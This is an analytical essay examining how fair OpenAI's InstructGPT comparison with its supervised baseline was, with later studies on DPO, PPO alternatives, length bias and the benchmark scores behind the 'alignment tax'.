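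The difference in answer length is the most important one to measure. Longer answers may well have been better, because a customer who asks for a story usually wants more than two sentences. But labelers could have written longer demonstrations if OpenAI had asked for them, so an advantage in length isn't necessarily an advantage of reinforcement learning.

### How much human judgment each model used

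A demonstration gives the SFT model one good answer to one prompt. For the reward model, labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,207 prompts, 2.6 times the number of prompts in the SFT set. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs of outputs to compare, for a total of about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

Those pairs overlap heavily. A labeler who puts A above B and B above C has already decided between A and C. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to put nine outputs in order, so a full ranking contains at most as much information as

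$$\log_2(9!) \approx 18.5$$

independent yes-or-no choices, about half of the 36 that a count of pairs suggests. Even with this discount, InstructGPT used far more human judgments than the SFT model did, and it had the demonstrations too.

This clearly favors InstructGPT, but it's hard to know how much more the labelers' work on InstructGPT cost, because Ouyang and colleagues don't report what they paid the labelers, in total or by the hour. *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes a supervised alternative to PPO, argues that at scale a good set of demonstrations often costs more than comparisons. That's plausible for long, carefully written answers, but less so for OpenAI's demonstrations, because reading and ranking up to nine outputs could easily take longer than writing 14 words. The labelers probably spent more time on the rankings than on the demonstrations.

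Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on the question. The 73.4% is good evidence for a company that already has an SFT model and is deciding whether to also pay for rankings and reinforcement learning. A company deciding how to spend a fixed labeling budget learns much less from it, because OpenAI didn't try spending the ranking budget on more demonstrations.

### A 6B reward model for every size

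Ouyang and colleagues used a 6B reward model throughout, more than four times the size of the 1.3B InstructGPT. Training the 1.3B InstructGPT also required a 6B value function and a frozen copy of the 1.3B supervised model, which brought the total to 14.6 billion parameters. Training the 1.3B SFT model involved only its own 1.3 billion, though the researchers then used the reward model to choose among finished versions.

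This favors InstructGPT for the smallest models. The headline result still holds for users, since running the 1.3B InstructGPT requires only a 1.3B model. But a lab that couldn't train anything larger than 1.3B parameters couldn't have followed the same recipe.

InstructGPT models of every size were trained with the same 6B reward model, which was 29 times smaller than the 175B InstructGPT. The researchers saw signs that a 175B reward model could predict labelers' choices better, so a larger one might have widened InstructGPT's lead. But in early experiments, 6B reward models produced equally strong PPO models. Using one reward model throughout also made it easier to see how the size of the trained model affected the results.

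The reward model had some extra training data because it started from a 6B GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly reading comprehension and question answering. The researchers kept this starting point for historical reasons and got similar results without it, so it probably didn't affect the comparison.

### Two supervised models

OpenAI trained two supervised models, using one as the baseline in the evaluations and the other as the starting point for InstructGPT's PPO training. The baseline went through the demonstrations 16 times, while the other model went through them only twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

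The extra passes improved human ratings, so the baseline was probably better than the model InstructGPT started from. If so, the 73.4% understates how much PPO improved the starting model. But the choice of starting model seems to have mattered little to the final result. OpenAI tried several, trained with one or two passes and up to 50% pretraining text, and labelers rated the resulting PPO models about the same.

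OpenAI also tried to make the baseline strong. It tested five learning rates (which set how far each update moves the parameters) for the 175B SFT model and seven for the smaller ones. It kept the version of each model with the highest reward-model score, because this score predicted human preferences better than the usual measure, loss on unseen demonstrations. Since the reward model was trained on the labelers' rankings, the SFT baseline also benefited slightly from them.

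OpenAI chose InstructGPT's learning rate by having labelers rate the models' answers. These ratings are closer to the final test than the reward-model score used to select the baseline, so the method slightly favors InstructGPT. At 175B the effect must be tiny, because compute limits allowed only two learning rates. The margin of ±2 points on the win rate implies a standard error of about 1 point. If the two versions were equally good and OpenAI reported the one that happened to score higher, the expected gain would be 1/√π standard errors, or about half a point.

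The pretraining text could have been a more serious confound. During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT trained on eight pretraining examples for every answer it generated, about two million in total, while the SFT baseline trained on none during fine-tuning. This probably explains InstructGPT's higher score on the SQuAD reading test, but not why labelers preferred it to the baseline, since they liked plain PPO, which left out the pretraining text, about as much.

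Ouyang and colleagues don't give the SFT model's temperature in the human evaluations. The paper's printed samples use a temperature of 1 for InstructGPT and 0.7 for GPT-3, which does badly at higher temperatures. Reinforcement learning usually concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so a temperature of 1 would probably have been riskier for the SFT model than for InstructGPT.

### Judges with new instructions

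The labelers who judged the final models had also supplied the training data, but by then OpenAI had told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. On low-stakes tasks, however, they were still supposed to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless.

This change probably hurt InstructGPT more than the SFT model, because PPO had pushed InstructGPT further toward what labelers preferred under the old instructions. When the researchers asked the 175B InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Under the final instructions, labelers should prefer a useless answer to that one. But only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts involved sensitive content of any kind, so the overall effect on the win rate was probably small.

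Earlier changes to the instructions may have had the opposite effect. The researchers revised them throughout the project as they worked out what they wanted to measure. Labelers wrote most of the SFT prompts early on, so many of the demonstrations probably follow an older, less considered standard than the later rankings do.

InstructGPT may also have learned habits that these judges liked. OpenAI had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that this taught the model to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT began by saying that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. If the final judges were still following that instruction, they would have rated such answers higher than most readers would. The labelers who had supplied no training data ranked the models similarly, but they also worked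 from OpenAI's instructions.

### The baseline that OpenAI could have added

OpenAI could have removed several of these differences by training one more supervised model, without any new labeling. A labeler had already ranked outputs for each of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, so OpenAI could have fine-tuned a model on a top-ranked output for each prompt. This would have given the model the customer prompts, much of the benefit of the rankings, and longer answers wherever labelers preferred them.

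A model trained on labelers' favorite outputs could have been a serious rival. If one model wrote all the outputs for a prompt and a perfectly consistent labeler picked the best, that favorite would usually beat another output from the same model. By the same reasoning as for best-of-N, it would win 80% of the time if it was the best of four, and 90% if it was the best of nine. A model trained on the favorites would win less often, because real labelers are less consistent and the model wouldn't match the favorites' quality perfectly. But most of the outputs that labelers ranked came from supervised models, so OpenAI had the data to train a supervised model that might have beaten the SFT baseline comfortably.

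*SuperHF* describes this kind of training as a straightforward baseline, but argues that a reward model gets more out of the same comparisons because it can generalize to new outputs. The argument is reasonable, and PPO did use the reward model to score outputs that no labeler had seen. The evidence is weaker, because *SuperHF* cites the 2020 summarization paper, which didn't include the baseline either.

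Ouyang and colleagues suggest alternatives to PPO, including imitating a subset of the comparison data and expert iteration, in which a model generates many outputs, trains on the best ones and repeats the process. If the reward model picked the best outputs, expert iteration would use everything InstructGPT used except PPO. Comparing it with InstructGPT would then show what PPO adds, and comparing it with imitation of the outputs labelers ranked highest would show what the reward model adds.

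## What have later experiments found when they ran the missing comparisons?

Later experiments support the central claim of both OpenAI papers, that comparisons can improve a model beyond what demonstrations teach it. With more than about a thousand labels, this usually holds even when researchers put the same labeling effort into both approaches. But the gains are often smaller than OpenAI's, longer answers account for part of them, and simpler methods than PPO sometimes do as well. Most of the newer studies use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and have a language model judge the results, so we can't tell from them how a better-matched SFT model would have done against InstructGPT.

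### Equal budgets for demonstrations and comparisons

In both OpenAI papers, the supervised model received less human labor than the RLHF model. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, fixed the total number of labeled examples and varied the share that were demonstrations. They trained models more than 1,000 times, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. The four tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school math.

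With fewer than about 1,000 examples, models did best when all of them were demonstrations. With more, models did better when most of the examples were comparisons, and a ratio of three comparisons to one demonstration worked well. OpenAI's mix for InstructGPT was close to this, since 28% of its labeled prompts had demonstrations and the rest had rankings.

On three of the four tasks, training on 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons worked as well as training on 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. The larger set had more of both, so its extra 13,750 demonstrations must have added very little, and they may even have done harm.

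Counting examples assumes that a demonstration costs as much as a comparison. This is roughly right by the published estimates the researchers cite, which are $0.50 to $1 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison. They also tried cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Demonstrations were better value only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons. The second condition could apply to InstructGPT, whose labelers wrote very short demonstrations but ranked up to nine outputs at a time.

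The summarization test has the same problem as the 2020 experiment, because it again used Reddit TL;DRs as demonstrations and OpenAI's own comparisons. The other tasks are fairer, since the researchers paired human demonstrations with human comparisons, and synthetic with synthetic. On math, though, even the best mix of demonstrations and comparisons was only modestly better than demonstrations alone. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so its results support the use of comparisons more than the use of reinforcement learning.

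OpenAI had run a narrower test in 2021 that did use reinforcement learning. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarize novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. The budget test used 6B models and passages from the beginnings of books. The same trained labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, so the supervised model could learn the standard its judges applied. This is essentially the control that Stiennon and colleagues had called too expensive a year earlier, and several researchers worked on both projects.

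A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each produced clearly better summaries than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Each comparison took only a third as long to collect as a demonstration, so in both cases the mixed data took two-thirds as long to collect as the demonstrations alone.

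Wu and colleagues also told labelers to judge each summary in light of its length, so length is less likely to explain the result than it was in 2020. The book experiment is probably the best evidence that the 2020 summarizer would have beaten a supervised model trained on good demonstrations. By 2020, OpenAI had collected 64,832 comparisons, far more than it took for comparisons to outperform demonstrations in the book experiment. But the margin might have been much smaller, because the supervised model with good demonstrations did as well as the model trained on comparisons up to about 10,000 labels.

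### Why a model may learn more from its own outputs

DPO and reinforcement learning can use exactly the same comparisons, so comparing them helps isolate what reinforcement learning contributes. DPO starts from the reward with a KL penalty that both OpenAI papers used. For a reward *r* and a penalty of size *β*, the best possible model gives an answer *y* to prompt *x* the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

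where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so the term cancels, which leaves a loss for the language model itself:

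$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO adjusts the model to make this loss small on a fixed set of comparisons. The model never generates any text during training.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that both routes lead to the same model if the optimization is perfect and the reward model and language model can represent the same set of reward functions. A reward model also can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the comparisons. In theory, then, training a reward model and generating new text to score with it wastes computation.

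In practice it helped. Swamy and colleagues returned to OpenAI's Reddit task with Pythia, a family of open models. One group of models used DPO on the original human comparisons. For the other, the researchers trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the current summarizer write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the pair that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Both groups started from the same SFT model and used the same optimizer and settings. The models that learned from their own summaries had win rates 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used less of the data. (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was the judge.)

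The gap wasn't due to extra training steps, because the number of steps was the same. It doesn't seem to be due to more training text either, since nearly tripling the number of prompts for the self-generated data barely changed the win rate.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. On this view, a reward model learns more from the same comparisons because its task is simpler, and reinforcement learning then searches for summaries that the reward model scores highly. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the summarizer.

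They then looked for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With summaries of only two words, training on the model's own outputs added only about one point. It also added nothing when the researchers replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference summary. The ROUGE result is weaker evidence because the reward model couldn't see the reference and may have been too inaccurate to help. The two-word test is cleaner, and the gap nearly vanished as the theory predicted, but other explanations might predict the same result.

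This work also casts doubt on part of OpenAI's case against imitation. Stiennon and colleagues had argued that supervised models never learn to continue from their own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues point out that training on its own mistakes helps a model mainly if it can recover from them, and a language model normally can't go back and delete a bad word.

Two studies from 2026 found that the source of the training text matters a lot. *CroCo* (2026), which studied preference tuning across languages, trained the 9B model EuroLLM on comparisons between outputs of another model, aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points, and often barely changed or fell slightly. When EuroLLM learned from comparisons between its own outputs, it improved in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the gap to which model produced the outputs rather than to their quality. That may be too strong, since aya-3B is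 a third of EuroLLM's size and its outputs could have been worse. DPO on aya-3B's outputs still beat supervised fine-tuning on them.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) removed reinforcement learning. Its method samples eight answers to each question from the current model, trains on the correct ones that are short enough with the ordinary supervised loss, and then samples again from the updated model. The method did worse when it generated data in large batches, and so often trained the model on answers from an older version of itself. The paper concludes that fresh samples are the main reason for success in both its method and reinforcement learning. This result may carry over only partly to human preferences, because a program can check the answers to the paper's tasks, which leaves no imperfect reward model to exploit. But it supports nostalgebraist's suspicion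 from 2020 that any method that trains on a model's own samples could get much of the benefit.

However, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes learning from one's own outputs as reshaping what a model already does, because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Demonstrations can show it something new. In *Balancing the Budget*, untuned models often answered math problems with a single word or phrase, and training on 10,000 comparisons didn't teach them to lay out their reasoning in the required format. Using a tenth of that budget for demonstrations first largely solved the problem, and similarly small amounts of demonstration data raised math scores by 15% to 20%. This supports OpenAI's decision to begin with supervised fine-tuning in both papers.

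Supervised training might also benefit from demonstrations that resemble the model's own writing. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) proposes choosing answers to which the base model already assigns fairly high probability, so that fine-tuning changes less of what the model learned in pretraining. If this works well, a model can get some of the benefit of learning from its own outputs without preference comparisons.

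### The same comparisons without PPO

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO with imitating the preferred outputs and with expert iteration, the two simpler methods that Ouyang and colleagues had suggested. The study used about $3,000 worth of human comparisons.

AlpacaFarm fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations written by an OpenAI model. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of this SFT model's outputs on another 10,000 instructions, and each method used those comparisons as training data. In the final test, crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO.

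| Method | What it does with the comparisons | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | reinforcement learning against a reward model | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | reward model picks from 1,024 SFT outputs | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | supervised training on best-of-N outputs | 45.7% |
| SFT | nothing | 44.3% |
| FeedME | supervised training on the preferred outputs | 37.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | nothing, and no demonstrations | 6.5% |

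The margins are about two points, so expert iteration was roughly level with SFT, and only PPO and best-of-N clearly improved on SFT. By the log-odds estimate, PPO's answers would beat the SFT model's about 61% of the time and would beat expert iteration's about 59% of the time. That makes PPO worth using, though its win rate against SFT is much lower than InstructGPT's 73.4%.

FeedME, which imitates the preferred outputs, did no better than ignoring the comparisons, which suggests that the reward model mattered. But this was a hard test for FeedME. Each crowdworker chose between two outputs of the same model, and even a perfect judge's pick would beat a fresh output from that model only two times in three. Individual crowdworkers agreed with the majority just 66% of the time. OpenAI's labelers chose among more outputs per prompt, so a supervised model trained on their favorites might have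 done considerably better than FeedME.

Drawing 1,024 outputs was also unnecessary. Best-of-16 won 51% of comparisons with Davinci003, so the gains from sampling more outputs had stopped somewhere before 1,024. Dubois and colleagues saw human win rates rise and then fall as they optimized harder against the reward model, as OpenAI had in 2020.

*SuperHF* came to nearly the opposite conclusion about PPO. Its method resembles expert iteration but takes many small steps. At each step, the current model generates 16 answers and takes a supervised training step on the one the reward model scores highest, with a KL penalty. All the models were versions of LLaMA 7B. When both methods started from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, SuperHF scored higher than PPO on a reward model that neither had trained against. GPT-4 also ranked the SuperHF model first among eight models.

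In that ranking, the PPO model trained from the same fine-tuned model did worse than that model. PPO that makes a model worse is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't refute *AlpacaFarm*, but it does show how hard PPO is to use. In the researchers' tuning experiments, 37% of PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward, while 85% of *SuperHF* runs increased it. The researchers needed many months to get PPO to work acceptably. Each *SuperHF* training run took about six times as long as a PPO run, but *SuperHF* needed far fewer attempts.

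FeedME did fairly well in GPT-4's ranking in *SuperHF*, but poorly with crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm*. The *SuperHF* version was trained on 49,516 preferred outputs, about five times as many as the *AlpacaFarm* version. GPT-4's preferences were also circular, with FeedME losing to Alpaca (a model trained on outputs from GPT-3.5), Alpaca losing to the SuperHF model, and the SuperHF model losing to FeedME. A single ranking can't represent these results, so the exact order deserves little weight.

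The studies also seem to disagree about DPO. It tied with PPO at 46.8% in *AlpacaFarm*, where language models imitated the crowdworkers both as labelers and as judges, but it trailed by 10 points or more in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The likely reason is that both outputs in every *AlpacaFarm* pair came from the model that DPO was about to train, while *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used OpenAI's 2020 comparisons, which came from a wide mix of models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced those with comparisons between the SFT model's own summaries, one round of DPO did about as well as the version with a reward model. A second round, using summaries from the improved model, still helped. DPO may therefore be a good substitute for PPO when the comparisons are between outputs of the model being trained, and a weaker one otherwise.

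### How far can good demonstrations go?

In *AlpacaFarm*, fine-tuning on demonstrations raised LLaMA's win rate from 6.5% to 44.3%, and PPO added another 11 points. In log-odds, PPO accounted for about 15% of the total gain, compared with the rough estimate of 40% to 50% for InstructGPT. One likely reason is that *AlpacaFarm*'s demonstrations came from a strong OpenAI model, which left less room for training on comparisons to improve the model.

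In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples to see how good a model could become with only a few excellent demonstrations. Three-quarters of the examples were highly rated posts from Stack Exchange and Reddit and articles from wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The answers averaged close to 700 tokens, far longer than InstructGPT's demonstrations.

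Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than Davinci003's 65% of the time, Google's Bard's 58% of the time, and GPT-4's 43% of the time. They preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's in the remaining 57% of cases.

The result is impressive for 1,000 examples, but it isn't a controlled test of RLHF. LIMA and Davinci003 started from different base models, and the researchers never trained LIMA further on comparisons. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Different researchers wrote the training prompts, but the paper says the two groups had significant contact beforehand and so shared some assumptions. The result shows that a supervised model can beat an RLHF model if its base model and demonstrations are good enough, but not how much RLHF would have improved LIMA.

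The smaller experiments in *LIMA* are more useful for judging OpenAI's baseline. When 7B models were each trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering the answers for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped, but adding examples of the same kind did little. OpenAI's 2022 demonstrations were weak in quality and variety, so better ones could plausibly have improved the SFT baseline without reinforcement learning.

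Zhou and colleagues concluded more broadly that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the right style for talking to users. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested it by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 grade-school math problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of new math problems right, and the math version got 46.5%. As they added math examples, formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling.

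*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found a similar divide. Changes in style were enough to make a base model safe and non-toxic, but it still did worse than the fully tuned model on math and TruthfulQA. The hypothesis therefore seems roughly right about safety and toxicity, but wrong about reasoning.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to the math problems. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the math version 0.24% of the time, although the LIMA version was right less than a third as often. The judging prompt came from *LIMA* and suits open-ended chat better than arithmetic, and on another reasoning task GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model. Still, a model can evidently win 84% of comparisons with much worse answers, at least when the judge doesn't check them.

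### How much of the gain is length?

A judge can notice an answer's length without checking anything it says. *A Long Way to Go* measured the effect of length by training LLaMA 7B with PPO on three datasets: web questions with human comparisons (WebGPT), technical questions with comparisons based on users' votes (Stack), and dialogues with synthetic comparisons (RLCD). The researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each range. Any remaining gain came from a shift to longer answers.

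They also trained models with PPO on a reward based only on how close an answer's length was to a target, with targets longer than the SFT model's usual answers. As a last baseline, they picked the longest of eight answers from the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT then PPO | 100, then 230 | 203, then 257 | 59, then 94 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
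| Win rate over SFT: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT: PPO on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT: longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training a model with a reward for length alone worked nearly as well as using a reward model trained on comparisons, which reflects badly on those reward models. But the judges, a set of language models imitating people, didn't simply prefer longer text. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, half as many as ordinary PPO's, and won nearly as often. On RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the length-only model did, but performed much worse. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty blocks easy ways of adding words, such as repetition, so the model learns to be more descriptive instead.

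Length may well have had a smaller effect in InstructGPT. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for OpenAI's 2022 reward model, and training against a weak reward model teaches little besides writing longer answers. The win rates over SFT were also far below InstructGPT's 73.4%. But OpenAI's SFT model had learned to be brief, so it may have had more to gain from longer answers.

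*AlpacaFarm* offers similar evidence. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters and the PPO model's averaged 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but it capped answers at 300 tokens.) The crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers. They even preferred the 7B PPO model to ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a similar test with simulated judges and no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with Davinci003, and the PPO model won 44% of its comparisons with the same model.

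This kind of training doesn't have to make answers longer. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training cut PPO's answers from 230 tokens to 128, and judges liked them about as much, though the same change made answers worse on the other two datasets. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* uses a model's own outputs to shorten its answers. In *Balancing the Budget*, the judge was instructed to prefer concise summaries and given an example in which the shorter one was better. Comparisons still helped, so the model must have learned something from them besides length.

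### Rebuilding the Reddit summarizer

Huang and colleagues rebuilt the whole 2020 pipeline with Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. They used a single learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had tuned it separately for each stage, and they repeated the training with four random seeds. After RLHF, larger models wrote better summaries, as OpenAI had found, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models beat OpenAI's released 1.3B summarizer.

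GPT-3.5, which had supplied none of the training comparisons, judged the summaries. That partly answers nostalgebraist's complaint that the 2020 model won because its judges had also trained it. But the replication reused the human reference summaries and OpenAI's comparisons, so it shows that the method works when other researchers use it, but not whether good demonstrations would have worked as well.

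The claim about size is harder to check. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 review, noted that nobody had yet published a thorough comparison of how RLHF and supervised models improve as they grow. Wu and colleagues did try two sizes in their book project. On whole books, reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised training at 175B parameters, but the improvement was smaller at 6B. The reinforcement learning models were trained on more data, so the comparison wasn't even, but it suggests that the benefit of RLHF needn't shrink in larger models.

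Preference tests also don't measure how varied a model's answers are. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that RLHF models generalize well to new prompts but concentrate on a narrow set of likely responses. In theory, a model trained to maximize reward with no KL penalty would give its highest-scoring answer every time. *SuperHF* reports a similar result for its own method. Without the penalty, rewards reached their highest level, but the answers became very similar to one another. Some models began apologizing and refusing to answer, and others claimed to work in technical support at a large technology company. Restoring the penalty lowered the reward slightly and kept the answers almost as varied as the base model's.

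## Does being preferred mean that the small model was as capable as the large one?

The small model was not as capable. Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, but the larger model scored higher on all eight of the paper's tests of reading, reasoning, sentiment and translation. Many people still took the labelers' preference to mean that human feedback improved a model as much as making it a hundred times larger.

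### How the claim lost its limits

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the InstructGPT paper that RLHF did more to make language models helpful to users than a 100-fold increase in size. They concluded that spending on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' language tasks.

Jan Leike, who co-led the project, gave a shorter version in AIwire's *Latest OpenAI GPT-3 Research Finds That Larger Models Not Always Best*. He said that aligning the models "makes them more useful than training a 100x larger model", and didn't mention the customers' tasks. Andresen, in the article for Scale AI, wrote about "performance" instead of usefulness and claimed that RLHF had improved it far more than size had. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, predicted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* that alignment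 work would keep increasing the "capability, intelligence, and scope" of neural networks.

Press reports were not equally careful. Tech Brew's *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI's answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation* (2022) was careful to say that a better-trained model could outperform a larger one "in some cases". The technology site The Decoder wrote that InstructGPT "beats GPT-3" despite its size, and added that academic tests showed no compromises. OpenAI's announcement made the same claim about academic tests directly after its sentence about the 1.3B model, but the claim is defensible only for models of equal size.

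InstructGPT came in three sizes, the largest as big as GPT-3, but *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), a Fortune newsletter, described it as a single model with 1.5 billion variables that was replacing GPT-3 as OpenAI's default. Kahn did report that InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some benchmarks.

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), cites the result in a forecast of AI capabilities. It describes the small model as equivalent to one over 100 times larger "in terms of human rater preference", which keeps the most important qualification, that the equivalence is in preference. But the essay also counts the result among the gains it adds to growth in computing power when projecting what future models will be able to do, so readers could easily mistake the result for a gain in ability.

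### The benchmark scores

The paper's appendix gives scores for every model size, so readers can check whether the small model was as capable as the large one. The prompts in the tests below included worked examples, which help a base model recognize the task. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 6B GPT-3 | 175B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest next event (HellaSwag) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
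| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 58.7 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 79.8 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (RTE) | 58.5 | 54.5 | 68.2 | 61.4 |
| Labeling text positive or negative (SST) | 84.2 | 83.8 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Answering a series of questions (QuAC) | 36.0 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 45.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 69.8 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 35.3 |
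| French to English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 35.5 | 39.9 |

The 1.3B InstructGPT scored lower than both the 6B and the 175B GPT-3 on every test, though it trailed the 6B model by only one question out of 104 on the pronoun test. So on these tasks, human feedback helped less than a fivefold increase in size. The small InstructGPT scored about the same as the 1.3B GPT-3 it started from, a little better on three tests and a little worse on five.

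Without worked examples, the 175B GPT-3 again outscored the small model on all eight tests, but fine-tuning sometimes helped the small model much more than it had with examples. On the sentiment test, the 1.3B GPT-3 labeled 59% of the texts correctly and the 1.3B InstructGPT 81%, compared with 90% for the 175B GPT-3. Most of that improvement probably came from recognizing the task, because the 1.3B GPT-3 reached 84% with examples but no fine-tuning. The 1.3B SFT model, fine-tuned only on demonstrations, reached 87% without examples.

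The small InstructGPT scored higher than the 175B GPT-3 on summarization, with a ROUGE score (which measures overlap with reference summaries) of 0.214 against 0.196. On TruthfulQA, an automatic grader rated 28.5% of the small model's answers both true and informative, against 25.1% for GPT-3.

Size had little effect on either test. Going from 6B to 175B didn't improve GPT-3's summarization score, and going from 1.3B to 175B raised its TruthfulQA score only from 19% to 25%. On TruthfulQA, human graders put the small model slightly below the GPT-3 of its own size. PPO without pretraining text scored 52% at 1.3B on the automatic measure, so mixing in that text seems to have removed most of the small model's gain.

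### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues call the loss of other abilities during this kind of training an "alignment tax". They worried about it because customers might choose a less aligned model if the aligned one was worse at tasks they cared about.

The loss probably arises because the reward depends only on answers to customers' prompts. If an update makes the model better at writing advertisements but worse at French, the reward does not penalize the decline in French. Supervised fine-tuning has the same weakness. When the prompts had no worked examples, the 175B model's score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after training on demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning.

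PPO-ptx adds a second goal to the training:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(z)\big]$$

The first term is the reward used in ordinary PPO, including the KL penalty. In the second, *z* is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the term grows when the model gives that passage a higher probability. *γ* sets the weight of this second term. If a change improves the model's answers but makes it worse at predicting ordinary text, the second term falls.

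The researchers tuned *γ* on the 1.3B model. Scores on SQuAD and DROP recovered once *γ* reached about 20, and the researchers used 27.8 for all model sizes. That value lowered the reward somewhat but made little difference to labelers' ratings.

A stronger KL penalty worked much worse. The researchers raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself. The reward dropped sharply, and the scores still didn't fully recover, probably because the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covers far more subjects and styles.

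PPO-ptx recovered most of the lost benchmark performance when the prompts had worked examples. Without examples, the 175B InstructGPT was still 4 to 5 points behind GPT-3 on SQuAD and translation and 12 points behind on DROP (15.2 against 27.5).

Much of the DROP loss may be a matter of format. The test scores an answer by its word overlap with a short target. If the target is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The second-largest group was people aged 25 to 44", all three target words are there, but they make up only a third of the answer. The score is the harmonic mean of those two fractions:

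$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.5$$

A correct answer in a full sentence gets half marks. Examples in the prompt show the model how short its answers should be, which could explain why the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.

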